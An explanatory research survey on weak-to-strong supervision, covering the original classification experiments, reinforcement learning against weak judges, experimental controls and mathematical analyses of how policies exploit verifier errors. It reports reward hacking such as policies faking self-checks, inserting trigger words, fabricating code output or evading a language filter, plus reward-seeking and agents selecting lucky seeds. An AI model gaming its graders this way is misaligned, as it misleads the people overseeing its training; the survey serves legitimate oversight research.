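# Weak-to-strong experiments in reasoning, reinforcement learning and agentic tasks

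## The original weak-to-strong experiment and what it left out

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a less capable AI model supervises the training of a more capable one. The less capable model stands in for human supervisors, and the more capable one for an AI system that outperforms them. A team at OpenAI introduced the design in December 2023, and much of the later work has kept the team's setup, vocabulary and measure of success.

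The motivation comes from how developers train language models. In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus, and picks up most of its knowledge. Developers then adjust it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on prompts paired with the outputs they want, which makes those outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of the model's own responses. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks RLHF into three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the first model against the reward model's ratings. The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that gives a single score. The model being optimized, which writes the responses,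 is called the policy.

All of this depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when they no longer can. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

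This problem is hard to study directly because when supervisors can't judge the answers, experimenters usually can't either. Burns and colleagues therefore had a small model supervise a large one on questions whose answers people already know. The small model can't reliably judge the answers, but the experimenters can still measure how many the large model gets right. They expected the large model to do better than imitate its supervisor because pretraining may already have taught it how to do the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, the weak supervisor only has to draw out a skill the large model already has.

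### Three training runs and one ratio

The experiment takes a dataset with known answers and a pair of pretrained models, one small and one large. Then come three rounds of fine-tuning:

1. The weak supervisor: the experimenters fine-tune the small model on half of the data, with correct labels, and have it label the other half. On the language tasks its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct.
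2. The strong student: they fine-tune the large model on the small model's labels. It gets no correct labels in this run.
3. The strong ceiling: they fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, to find out what it can do with good supervision.

All three models then take the same test, which the experimenters grade against the correct answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

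PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. (A student that falls below its supervisor gets a negative PGR.)

A side experiment tested image classification. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model pretrained without labels. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The student therefore gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%. A student built on a second version of DINO reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct labels, a PGR of 57.8%. The second student had the higher PGR despite being less accurate, so a PGR is hard to interpret without the three scores used to calculate it.

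### What the students recovered

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The 22 language datasets consisted of yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics, commonsense and sentiment. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller than the student. PGR rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students.

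Chess puzzles, where the model had to produce the best next move in a position, showed the opposite trend. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as student size increased. Some students trained by very weak supervisors even played worse than the same model with no fine-tuning on the puzzles. PGR can't show this because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling.

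The third task, predicting which of several ChatGPT responses a person had preferred, was the closest to real practice because reward models do the same job. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

The original experiment also tested ways to improve on plain fine-tuning, and the method that helped differed by task. Passing labels up through a chain of intermediate models helped on chess, only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Reward modeling improved when the student first trained on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR.

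The remedy that drew the most attention was the auxiliary confidence loss, for the language tasks. It changes the target that the student trains toward:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, while the student leans toward "correct", which the loss counts as 1. With α, the weight on the student's prediction, at 0.75, the setting for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student trains mostly toward its own prediction. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels have the most influence early on. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

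OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), led with the result that a GPT-2-level model could bring out most of GPT-4's abilities, with performance close to GPT-3.5's. That result holds for yes-or-no language questions when the confidence loss is used. The method also sets its rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "correct", which is practical only when there are few possible answers and has no obvious counterpart when the output is a proof or a program.

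Later work has reached a much higher PGR on similar tasks. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a team of Claude agents had found a method with a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. Two researchers tuning earlier methods by hand had reached 0.23. The models were small, and the task was again binary classification. Another of the agents' top methods gave no significant gain on a production-scale model.

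### Why the student didn't just copy

It isn't obvious that a student should outperform its supervisor when it is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data the student ought to reproduce those labels perfectly, which would make the performance gap recovered (PGR) zero.

When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels, so it doesn't count as a method. Because accuracy can fall as training continues, the number of weak labels also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a mostly theoretical paper, argues for an intermediate number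 and cites large distillation studies in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

But the students copied the supervisor's errors less than one would guess. On questions the supervisor had answered wrongly, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit the wrong labels.

Some synthetic tests suggest why. When the experimenters made weak labels by flipping correct ones at random, the student ended up far more accurate than its labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. When they built a supervisor out of a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could predict every mistake, it barely improved on its supervisor. The two sets of labels were equally accurate, so a student's performance depends heavily on the kind of mistakes its supervisor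 makes as well as on how many. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which reran the setup on 12 pairs of open-weight models, offers a related explanation based on complementary knowledge, in which the supervisor and student know different things and the trained student can combine them.

### Where the analogy may flatter the method

Burns and colleagues name two respects in which their setup may be easier than the real problem.

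"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls the first difference imitation saliency. A future model trained on an enormous amount of human writing will be very good at predicting human raters' judgments, including their mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the judgments of a GPT-2-sized model. In an extreme test of this problem, every prompt included the weak model's answer, so the strong model could simply copy it. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The test was contrived, but given such a large drop, the finding that bigger students copy less offers little reassurance.

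The other is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining text already contained examples of people doing these tasks, or very similar ones, at human level. There would be no such examples of a superhuman skill, so it might be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly addresses this, since DINO was pretrained without any labels and still beat AlexNet.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect depends on pretraining. Yao and colleagues used snapshots from across the pretraining of two models, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, as strong students under a supervisor of about a billion parameters. The task was to predict preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest snapshots (about the first 15 for Pythia) failed to beat their supervisor. Later snapshots did steadily better, until performance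 leveled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, though the improvement they describe is gradual.

In their mathematical model, a student that starts from random weights can't learn a hard concept even from correct labels, because noise overwhelms the signal. Pretraining puts the student close enough to the right answer for the signal to outweigh the noise, and its error then falls to a floor that depends on the supervisor's bias. In the experiments, students did better when a linear classifier could easily read the concept from the snapshot's internal activations, and this predicted success better than the snapshot's pretraining loss did.

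This fits the idea that weak supervision brings out what a model already has, but it is weaker evidence that weak supervision can work only this way. Yao and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained only a small layer on top, so their students had to rely largely on what the network had learned in pretraining. They tested only reward modeling, and they acknowledge theoretical settings in which a student beats its supervisor with no pretraining at all.

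### The missing reinforcement learning

The students in the original experiments gave only short outputs (a yes or no, a chess move or a preference). None wrote out its reasoning or took a series of actions. The other big omission was reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues trained reward models and measured their accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they write that they "do not study the RL step". They left to future work the question of whether a reward model with a high PGR would stay accurate when a policy is optimized against it. Later experiments have studied weakly supervised reward models, but accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons can't answer that question by itself.

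Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that exist before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the policy writes responses during training, and their scores determine which kinds of response become more common in the next round. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the model as it was learning. The two did about equally well early on, then the second pulled clearly ahead as its answers drifted away from the original ones. *DeepSeekMath* also warns that, because of this drift, an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, and experiments with retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers.

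In RLHF the score comes from a reward model fitted to people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) a language model supplies the preferences or grades, so a weak model judging a strong policy is a case of RLAIF. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no learned reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function for tasks, such as mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check.

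Many recent experiments turn these scores into learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also comes from *DeepSeekMath*. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the words of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a large change in these probabilities can count in a single update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. PPO, the older standard method, needs a second model about the same size as the policy to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group average instead.

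*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the version with a verifier that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Say the policy writes eight answers and the verifier accepts two. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two accepted answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. (If the verifier accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the rewards from that question teach the policy nothing.)

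If a weak judge replaces the verifier, one of the two accepted answers may be wrong. It would still get the same +1.73 as the right one, because the formula doesn't distinguish correct rewards from mistaken ones. If the wrong answer has a feature that tends to make the judge wrongly accept answers, later groups will probably contain more answers with that feature, and the judge will reward those too. A policy can therefore add new mistakes to its own training data, whereas a student with fixed labels can copy its supervisor's mistakes but can't add to them.

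## Designing an experiment beyond classification

The original design required few decisions because the small model supplied fixed labels and three test scores summarized the result. When the student writes solutions or is trained with reinforcement learning, the experimenter has to decide what the weak supervisor supplies, whether it changes during training, what makes it weak, and how to check the student's answers without relying on it. These choices determine which failures the experiment can detect.

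### What the weak supervisor supplies

Training on demonstrations is closest to the original design. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, had a weak model write full solutions to math problems and fine-tuned a stronger model on them. This takes little compute, and the training data stays fixed. The drawback, as with labels, is that the training objective still favors a copy of the weak model, as *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to avoid this by transferring only the change that reinforcement learning made to the weak model's probabilities, rather than its overall behavior.

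Labels suit reward modeling, as in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), where a stronger reward model learns from a weak supervisor's preference labels. This setup keeps the three models of the original experiment, so its results are easy to compare with earlier ones, but it leaves out the reinforcement learning step.

The natural choice for studying exploitation is to use a weak judge's scores as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled their judge eight times per answer and used the share of favorable verdicts as the reward. Because the policy doesn't have to imitate the judge's own solutions, it can learn to produce much better ones, but it can also learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts.

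Critiques require the least from the supervisor. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's answers without having to supply a solution, label or verdict. The strong model then learns to answer without the critique as it would have answered with it. Much of the training signal therefore comes from the strong model itself, so a fair test needs a comparison run with no critique or an irrelevant one.

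### Frozen or changing

A frozen judge makes results easier to interpret, because if it accepts more answers than before, the answers must have changed. It is also fairly realistic, since a developer might well use last year's model to grade this year's.

If the judge changes during training, a rising acceptance rate could mean that the answers have become more convincing or that the judge has become more lenient. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained models that graded their own answers, and distinguished these explanations by having the original version of the model grade the later answers. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the original version's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing. Any experiment with a changing judge should keep a frozen copy for this check. However, a judge that never changes is easy to exploit,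 so a developer who can keep correcting the judge may do better than a frozen-judge experiment suggests.

### Weak in what sense

Parameter count is the easiest measure of weakness to report, but probably the least informative. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) paired a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge. Their task accuracy was nearly equal, with the judge solving 58.5% of the test problems and the policy 61%. Judges of about the same size from different developers also held up very differently under training.

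Task accuracy is a better measure, but which model is more accurate can change during a training run. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy, a larger Gemini model, started slightly below that and overtook the judge after a little training.

A model can also be good at solving problems and bad at grading them. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the policy had answered wrongly, but it accepted 72% of the policy's wrong answers, even though it was instructed to recompute the solution. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the judge's most important weakness is difficulty telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones, so this needs to be measured separately from its ability to solve problems.

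Finally, the supervisor can lack information. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The experimenter can precisely control this gap, and the judge can otherwise be as capable as anyone. But debaters can close part of the gap by quoting the story, which wouldn't work if the judge lacked a skill instead.

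None of these measures fully determines what a student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proved that for a simple class of students (linear learners with squared error), only the part of the supervisor's error that survives the student's training matters. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Real models aren't linear learners, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that the similarity between supervisor and student strongly predicts the student's gain. A report on an experiment should therefore say whether the two models come from the same family.

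### A task with a hidden answer key

The experimenter needs correct answers that never reach the supervisor or the policy during weakly supervised training. Math problems with a single final answer work well, as do programming problems with hidden tests.

The policy also has to make enough mistakes. A judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's true accuracy only if the judge accepts wrong answers, so the excess can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. If the policy is right 89% of the time, even a judge that accepts everything overstates its accuracy by only 11 points. A nearly solved benchmark can therefore make a poor judge look safe. Zhou made the policy err more often by preventing it from writing out its reasoning, which is convenient but artificial. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in a US high-school math competition.

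Grading against an answer key also produces errors. Wang first counted an answer as correct only if it followed a set format, but some policies had dropped the format while still solving the problems. A more lenient rule fixed most of this, but in a check of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the rule had marked wrong, 17 were right. Such errors make a judge look easier to fool than it is.

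A task can also have shortcuts that bypass the supervisor. The agents in Wen and colleagues' project noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was often correct, and on coding problems they ran the programs. High scores from such shortcuts are not evidence about weak supervision. The best protection is a test that nobody has tuned a method on. Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks out of the project until their methods were settled.

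### The controls to look for

A gold-reward run repeats the training recipe with correct rewards in place of the judge's. Without it, a flat accuracy curve could mean either that the judge's rewards were poor or that the recipe was too short or too weak to improve the policy. In Wang's runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the judges produced no detectable gain in either of two policies. Correct rewards raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so its flat results were due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points with correct rewards, too little to distinguish from zero, so its flat results can't be attributed to the judges.

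The runs being compared should use exactly the same training recipe. Kenton and colleagues compared training against a judge alone with a form of debate, in which a second copy of the policy criticizes each solution before the judge decides. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, so debate was not the only difference between the runs.

A prompting baseline measures what the strong model can do with a good prompt and no training. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labeled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. If a student trained on weak supervision can't beat the same model given only a good prompt, the supervision has added nothing. Wen and colleagues included this baseline, using a prompt that Anthropic had already optimized for its pretrained models.

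Experiments need several random seeds because runs with identical settings can differ a lot. In one of Wang's settings, a single run gained 8.5 points at its best checkpoint, while the average over four runs never rose more than 3 points. Choosing the best seed after seeing the test score is worse than using only one. Wen and colleagues' agents did this repeatedly, training each new generation of models from the previous generation's model with the luckiest seed.

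### When sharper sampling looks like learning

Accuracy also depends on how the experimenter generates answers from the model. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next piece of text at every step. Sampling at temperature 1 draws each piece according to the model's probabilities, and reinforcement learning usually generates its training answers this way.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains why the two can differ. A model may consider the correct answer more likely than any other single answer and still usually sample a wrong one, because the wrong answers together have more probability. Say the correct answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each. Sampling is right 40% of the time. Now square each probability and rescale so that they add up to 100%. The correct answer rises to 57%, and with the fourth power it reaches 84%. The model's favorite answer was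 correct all along, so it has learned nothing new about the problem. (If its favorite had been wrong, the same change would have made sampling less accurate.)

This change, called sharpening, can be large. *Sharpen Without Search* reports gains of up to 23 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from training without reference answers. A weak judge could produce a similar rise just by making the policy more consistent.

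Wang checked for sharpening after 50 training steps against a 3-billion-parameter judge. Sampled accuracy had risen by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one. Greedy accuracy had changed by 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither clearly different from zero, although with only 200 test problems a real gain of several points is still possible. The gold-reward runs showed the same pattern at step 50, so sharpening isn't a sign of a bad judge. But because of sharpening, a rise in sampled accuracy alone is poor evidence that the policy has learned to solve more problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in four samples also rose, so that measure doesn't help either.

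Correct rewards can do more than sharpen the model's output distribution. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only sharpening improved accuracy at first and then collapsed, while training on the task reward stayed stable and did better.

### Measuring the judge during training

The policy's answers drift during training, so even a frozen judge needs to be measured repeatedly. Zhou measures discrimination by subtracting the judge's false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) from its true positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts).

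Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four outcomes: right answers accepted (TP) or rejected (FN), and wrong answers accepted (FP) or rejected (TN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

This measure is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking (gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task) as a fall in this measure during training.

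Wang's fooled fraction adjusts for how lenient the judge was at the start:

fooled fraction = (current false positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

This measure is 0 at the start and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. Wang defines the onset as the first lasting rise above a threshold, such as 0.5, and the plateau as the average level late in training.

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers before training and 100 after, and 60 are right each time:

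| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Overall acceptance | 64% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 75% |
| Discrimination | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| MCC | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Fooled fraction | 0 | 0.67 |

The reward has risen by 24 points, but the policy is no better. However, MCC also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If the judge kept its initial error rates while the policy improved to 90 right answers out of 100, MCC would fall from 0.66 to about 0.53 without the policy exploiting the judge. MCC should therefore be reported with the false and true positive rates.

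Peak accuracy is the policy's best score at any checkpoint, and final accuracy is its score when training ends. Finding the peak requires the answer key, and the peak is biased upward because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. One of Wang's policies peaked 1.5 points above its starting accuracy of 33% and ended at 9%. A report should include both numbers, along with a stopping point chosen without the answer key.

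### Why one PGR is no longer enough

PGR uses a weak score as its floor. In classification, this was the supervisor's accuracy, because the supervisor and student did the same task. A supervisor that only judges grades solutions and doesn't have to write any, so several scores could serve as the floor.

Kenton and colleagues report a peak accuracy of 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with correct rewards. They say that debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Their floor is the judge-only run:

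(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

This measures how much debate adds to ordinary training against a judge. The original question was how far a student gets beyond its supervisor, so the floor should be 66.7%, the judge's score when solving the problems itself. With that floor, debate recovers about 76% of the gap, and the judge-only run recovers about 56%, compared with zero by definition under the reported measure.

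Because the gap is so small, the reported 45% is also sensitive to small changes in the ceiling, which comes from a single run. A ceiling one point higher would have reduced it to 37%, and one point lower would have raised it to 57%. All of these scores are peaks chosen with the answer key, so none of these ratios reflects what happened later in training.

The choice of floor matters even more when comparing papers. Yuan and colleagues use the weak teacher's accuracy as the floor. On competition math problems, their smallest teacher scored 32.2%. The student scored 52.0% when trained on that teacher's solutions and 80.2% when trained instead by reinforcement learning with correct rewards, which gives a recovery of 41%. The student had scored 60.2% before any of this training, and using that score as the floor gives a recovery of −41%.

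| Experiment | Reported floor | Reported recovery | Alternative floor | Recalculated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, debate | Judge-only run, 72.6% | 45% | Judge's own accuracy, 66.7% | 76% |
| Yuan and colleagues, smallest teacher | Teacher's accuracy, 32.2% | 41% | Untrained student, 60.2% | −41% |

Two experiments with very different outcomes reported similar figures, 45% and 41%. In one, the policy beat both its judge and the usual training method, while in the other, weak supervision made the student worse than it already was. Readers can only see this difference from the underlying scores, which are the accuracies of the supervisor, the untrained student, the weakly supervised student and the ceiling, plus the result of a judge-only run if the method is meant to help a judge.

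## How copying a supervisor's errors differs from exploiting them

A weakly supervised model can imitate its supervisor's errors by training on wrong labels or demonstrations and learning to give the same wrong answers. It can also exploit the supervisor's errors, which happens when training shifts the model toward wrong answers that the supervisor fails to catch and therefore rewards, even though the supervisor might never have given those answers itself. For example, a judge that can solve an equation may still accept a wrong solution that ends with a confident but false check of the result.

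### Fixed errors and errors that spread

The labels in supervised training don't change, so if 20% of them are wrong at the start, 20% are wrong throughout. In reinforcement learning, a mistake that appears in 1% of answers at the start can appear in half of them later if the supervisor keeps accepting it.

How far an error spreads depends on whether the policy can trigger it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of long decimal numbers. They added one kind of error at a time to a verifier that was always right, so they could track both the reward and the true accuracy. With the unmodified verifier, their two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

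When the verifier flipped some verdicts at random, training took longer but ended at about the same accuracy. The policy couldn't learn to exploit these errors because nothing in a wrong answer made the verifier more likely to accept it. When the verifier instead accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all answers then got the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from and its accuracy leveled off too low.

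Another verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of its answers, its reasoning stayed mostly correct, and its accuracy leveled off. When the word was "python", the policy began writing code and making up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Policies also learn to avoid wrongful rejections. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. The smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, and the larger one inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. In these experiments, wrongful rejections therefore mostly delayed learning, while accuracy could fall when a verifier accepted wrong answers.

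Experiments on programming problems also suggest that random errors do limited harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.89 when the verifier wrongly accepted 5% of bad programs and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones. The peak was 0.87 with both rates at 30%, and 0.78 with both at 50%, where the verdicts are random. These peaks come from runs with a single random seed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, finds the same contrast between random and exploitable errors, but adds that random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

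### Why a student that resists copying may still exploit

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. But what keeps a student from copying errors does little to stop it from exploiting them in reinforcement learning, so larger policies will not necessarily exploit fewer errors.

A student is less likely to learn a wrong label when its own knowledge favors a different answer. In reinforcement learning, the student gets a reward instead of a label, and the reward is the same for right answers and for wrong answers that the judge accepts. On hard problems, most of the reward can come from wrong answers. Suppose a student solves a problem 5% of the time, and the judge accepts all of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of all the student's answers, 5% are right and accepted and 28.5% are wrong and accepted, so about 85% of the answers that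 training reinforces are wrong.

The pattern of a supervisor's errors also affects copying and exploitation differently. A student can ignore scattered mistakes because they have little in common. If one mistake in a hundred follows a simple rule, such as leniency toward long answers, it has little influence on a student trained on a fixed dataset. But a policy trained on the supervisor's rewards can exploit that one rule on every question by writing long answers. A trait can also become more common without causing the reward. In a simple simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and traits that merely correlated with the reward became more common.

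A capable policy might also learn to work out what its grader likes and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this in models with different amounts of reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each model that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, wanted different things, then measured which one the model tried to please. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

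Exploitation doesn't depend on how that disagreement is resolved. Egashira and colleagues' policies exploited the arithmetic verifier without being told what it would accept.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out mathematically when training against a flawed verifier makes a policy worse. They divide responses into correct responses, accepted errors (which they call hacks) and rejected responses. The verifier stays the same throughout training, and they assume it accepts every correct response.

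Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, which is also the average reward. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then:

correctness = p × (1 − q)

Suppose p rises from 50% to 60% during training while q rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up by 10 points, but correctness has fallen from 40% to 36%. In general, the reward rises while correctness falls whenever:

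p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses. If the gain is larger, the policy improves even though a growing share of its accepted responses is wrong.

In one of their simulations, the change in correctness depended strongly on the starting value of q. When accepted errors made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

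To find out what makes q grow, Moya and colleagues treat training as gradient flow, in which the policy's parameters move smoothly in the direction that increases acceptance fastest. For each group of responses, they define a vector s, the gradient of the log of the group's probability. It points in the direction that makes the group more likely. The share q grows exactly when:

(s_error − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q × |s_error − s_correct|² > 0

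They call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. For example, learning to solve problems might also make a policy's answers more detailed and confident, and the errors the judge accepts might be even more detailed and confident. The term is negative when learning to give correct responses moves the policy away from accepted errors.

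The second term, hack bias, grows with q and is never negative, because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the rewarded responses. This creates a feedback loop in which more accepted errors push the policy more strongly toward accepted errors. But negative leakage can outweigh the bias and reverse the growth in accepted errors. Both terms also change with the policy, so growth at one point in training may not continue.

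### How a rare trick can take over

The simplest case in the paper has one prompt and three possible responses: one correct, one accepted error and one rejected. Each has its own adjustable number θ, and a higher θ makes that response more likely. (Formally, each probability is proportional to e^θ.)

Raising θ for an accepted response takes probability from the other two. Only the part taken from the rejected response increases acceptance. Since the rejected response has probability 1 − p, gradient flow changes the two numbers at these rates:

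rate for θ_correct = P(correct) × (1 − p)

rate for θ_error = P(error) × (1 − p)

The log of the odds P(error)/P(correct) is θ_error − θ_correct, so it changes at the rate:

(1 − p) × [P(error) − P(correct)]

Accepted errors therefore become more common relative to correct responses only if they already make up more than half of accepted responses. In the general condition, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so their sum is positive when q is above one half.

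A rare error looks harmless here, but the result depends on every response having its own parameter. A trick that fools a judge on one problem will often work on many others. Moya and colleagues don't analyze that case, so the following illustration extends theirs.

With K prompts that all have the same three probabilities, each correct answer still has its own θ, because solving one problem doesn't help with the next. The accepted error is the same trick on every prompt, such as falsely claiming to have checked the result, so a single θ controls it. The θ of the rejected responses stays fixed.

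Training increases the average acceptance over all the prompts. The parameter for one correct answer affects only one prompt, which counts for 1/K of that average. The trick's parameter affects all K prompts, so its K contributions of 1/K add up to 1:

rate for θ_correct = P(correct) × (1 − p) / K

rate for θ_trick = P(trick) × (1 − p)

On every prompt, the log-odds of the trick against the correct answer now change at the rate:

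(1 − p) × [P(trick) − P(correct)/K]

With K prompts, the trick gains once P(trick)/P(correct) exceeds 1/K, which means the trick makes up more than 1/(K + 1) of accepted responses. That threshold is 50% for one prompt, about 9% for 10 and about 1% for 100.

Suppose K is 100 and the policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time and uses the trick 1% of the time. The trick's parameter grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.0059. Each correct answer's parameter grows at 0.40 × 0.59 / 100, or about 0.0024. The trick's parameter therefore grows faster, even though correct answers are 40 times as common.

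Accuracy gives late warning of this. A correct answer becomes more likely as its own θ rises and less likely as the trick takes probability from it. Combining the two effects shows that accuracy falls only when:

P(trick)² > P(correct) × [1 − P(correct)] / K

With 40% correct answers and 100 prompts, that happens when the trick exceeds about 4.9% of all responses. But the trick starts increasing relative to correct answers at 0.4%, so between these two levels it spreads while accuracy is still rising.

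The assumption that correct answers share nothing is extreme, since a method learned on one problem usually helps with others. If each skill covers M of the K prompts, the threshold for the odds becomes M/K. When skills apply as widely as the trick, the threshold is odds of 1, or half of accepted responses. The threshold therefore depends on how much more widely the trick applies than the skills do. Real training also samples a limited number of answers, so a very rare trick can disappear or spread by chance.

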